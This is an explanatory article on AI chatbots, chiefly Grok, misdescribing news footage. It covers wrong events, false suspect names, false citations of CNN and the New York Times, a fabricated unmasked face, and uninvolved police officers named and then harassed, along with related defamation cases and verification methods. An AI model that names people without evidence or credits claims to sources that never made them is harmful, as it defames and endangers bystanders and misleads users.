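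Many people asked Grok about the footage. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. The table combines errors reported in two articles: *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, and *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an AFP report published by The Standard.

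| What users asked about | Grok's answer | What was true | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip of Ahmed and the gunman | An old video of a man climbing a palm tree, perhaps staged | News organisations had verified the clip | Wrong event |
| The name of the man in the clip | Edward Crabtree | Ahmed al Ahmed | Repeated a false report |
| A photograph of Ahmed | An Israeli hostage held by Hamas | Ahmed al Ahmed | Wrong identity |
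| Footage of another scene from the attack | Cyclone Alfred | The shooting | Wrong event |

The palm-tree answer is not an attribution error, because nobody in the clip climbs a palm tree. An attribution error would have been saying that the gunman disarmed the bystander. Grok may not even have misread the video. Its reply mentioned "searches across sources", so it could have matched the post to an older one without processing the frames.

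The Crabtree answer looks more like an attribution error, since it assigns a real action to the wrong man. But Grok got the name by relying on a fake news site whose web address was registered on the day of the attack. A model that tracked both men perfectly through the clip could have made the same mistake.

Grok's answers improved piecemeal. It withdrew the cyclone answer only after another user pressed it to look again. According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, Grok's answers about Ahmed gradually improved after users repeatedly corrected it. xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies," when AFP asked it for comment.

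### A bystander in the suspect's role

Three months earlier, a gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. As videos of the shooting spread, one user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. Grok answered that he "survives this one easily" and repeatedly described the real footage as a joke, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*.

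Other users asked Grok about a false post naming Michael Mallinson as the suspect. Grok's reply also identified him as the suspect and cited CNN, the New York Times and Fox News, according to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, and Grok had falsely attributed the claim to those outlets, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*.

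A Google summary about Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, came closest to an attribution error. When CBS News searched for Kozak's name on the evening after the shooting, Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, identified him as the person the FBI was looking for. It gave someone who was at the scene another person's role. Tests of attribution measure this error when a model makes it from footage, but Google said that its systems might have misinterpreted web content, so the confusion probably arose in text. The false answer no longer appeared the next morning.

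### Names for people whom nobody had named

In 2026, police in Hampshire, England, released body-camera footage of officers handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student who was telling them he had been stabbed. His killer had told them Nowak was the attacker. Users asked Grok who the officers were, and it named two people.

The police staff association confirmed to Full Fact that neither was involved. In Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill says she left the force in April 2024, more than a year before the stabbing. Posts with an old photo had linked her to the footage, and Grok may have repeated them, but it is unclear whether Grok also compared faces. Grok later acknowledged the error. By then, Hill had faced thousands of hostile posts, and police had moved her for her safety. Q Radio's *Ex police officer falsely identified by Grok in Henry Nowak arrest* reports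 that, according to the home secretary, a wrongly identified male officer also had to relocate.

A masked immigration agent shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis in January 2026. Users asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask in images from the videos, and it generated a face that PolitiFact describes as fictional. Gizmodo's *Stop using AI to unmask the ICE agent who killed Renee Good* reports that online posts accused Steve Grove, a gun-shop owner in Missouri, who told a local newspaper that he didn't work for ICE, wasn't in Minnesota and had 20 inches of hair.

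None of these incidents is a clear attribution error made from video. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because viewers notice a nonexistent palm tree far more easily than a punch attributed to the wrong man.

### Why corrections come too late

Hill first noticed one or two derogatory comments and thought little of them. Four to five hours later there were thousands. An ordinary newspaper correction takes longer than that to appear and reaches only some of the people who saw the claim.

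Copies of an error also keep circulating after it is corrected. CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect in the Kirk shooting before the authorities identified Tyler Robinson. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but users were already sharing the wrong person's name and face. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted an AI-enhanced photo of the suspect and later warned that the enhancement had distorted his face and clothes.

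A chatbot can also repeat a claim after someone has refuted it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) tracked Grok's replies about a fake war video. After X attached a user-written correction, Grok cited the correction in 67 replies, but in others still described the video as apparently real. Full Fact (2026) also got misinformation from several models, both before and after it had published on the claims.

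NewsGuard blames part of the problem on chatbots that now answer almost everything instead of declining. Its audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news nearly twice as often as a year earlier. Chatbots should have declined to answer a question like "who is the officer in this video?", since the police had named nobody.

### Who is liable

The best-known court rulings on false AI statements concern text, not descriptions of video, but some of the text errors are very similar. Forrester (2026) points out in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that true facts become a false answer when a system ties them to the wrong person or company. In 2023, ChatGPT stated that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison over a bribery scandal. The scandal was real, but Hood had reported it. His lawyers demanded a correction within 28 days, but he didn't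 sue, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of five such disputes.

Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026) notes that the early American results favour AI developers. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because a journalist had received a ChatGPT answer falsely stating that a legal complaint accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and Walters had proved neither negligence nor harm.

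This reasoning might protect a developer less well when the statement is about footage. If a clip shows a punch, someone who reads "the man in the grey shirt threw the punch" beside it has more reason to believe what they read than the journalist had. A newsroom that published the sentence would be in an even weaker position, because it presents its reports as fact. Leaving out the man's name might not help either, if people who know him can recognise him in the clip.

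In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a lawsuit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. The judge called such cases "a new frontier for defamation law" but didn't decide whether Google is liable (Claims Journal, 2026).

Two German courts have gone further, though both issued preliminary injunctions. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from repeating a public Grok post that contained a false statement about the funding of Campact, a campaign group, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly responsible for false AI Overviews about two publishers, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google is challenging that ruling. Forrester reads the two decisions as treating AI answers as the platform's own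 speech. On that view, a platform could not defend itself by arguing that its model had only summarised someone else's video.

### How visual investigators settle who did what

Visual investigators work more slowly and make narrower claims. After immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, a claim spread that one agent had taken a gun from him two seconds before another opened fire. In *What We Know About Claim Alex Pretti, Was Disarmed*, Duke (2026) checked the claim for the fact-checking site Lead Stories by going through the first viral video frame by frame.

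Duke follows one agent across videos, identifying him only by his grey coat. The agent reaches down with his right hand and stands up with something in it that "could be a handgun". A later video, filmed from further to the left, shows the same agent more clearly as he walks away.

A model that samples one frame per second would receive about two frames from those two seconds and might miss the agent's hand coming up.

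The method also depends on genuine footage. Another image of Pretti showed him holding a gun while agents pinned him down, but *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) established that someone had altered it with Google's Gemini. In the original, he was holding a phone. An investigator who started from the altered image could track every hand correctly and still reach a false conclusion about who was armed.

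The dispute in the Good case was over who did what. President Trump claimed that Good had tried to run over the agent who shot her. DW's *Fact check* (2026) compared two videos and concluded that she was steering away from him and that the car didn't run him over. In one still, DW circled the agent holding a gun so that readers wouldn't confuse him with the two beside him. A second angle is especially useful for such a claim because a car passing a person can look from one side as if it is hitting them.

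Each practice checks different steps of an attribution:

| Practice | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marking one person with a circle or a visible feature | Picking out the person | Someone else has the same coat |
| Going through the clip frame by frame | Locating the action and following the person | A body hides the decisive movement |
| Comparing a second angle at the same instant | Tying the action to the person and assigning the roles | The investigator aligns the clips wrongly |
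| Leaving the person unnamed | None of the five steps, but it avoids a false identification | Others supply a name |

Naming a person in a video requires evidence from outside the footage. The Bondi clip shows what the man in the white T-shirt did, but his name came from officials and local reporters. In the Nowak case, Hampshire police did not name the officers, and Grok and X users identified them as two people who weren't there.
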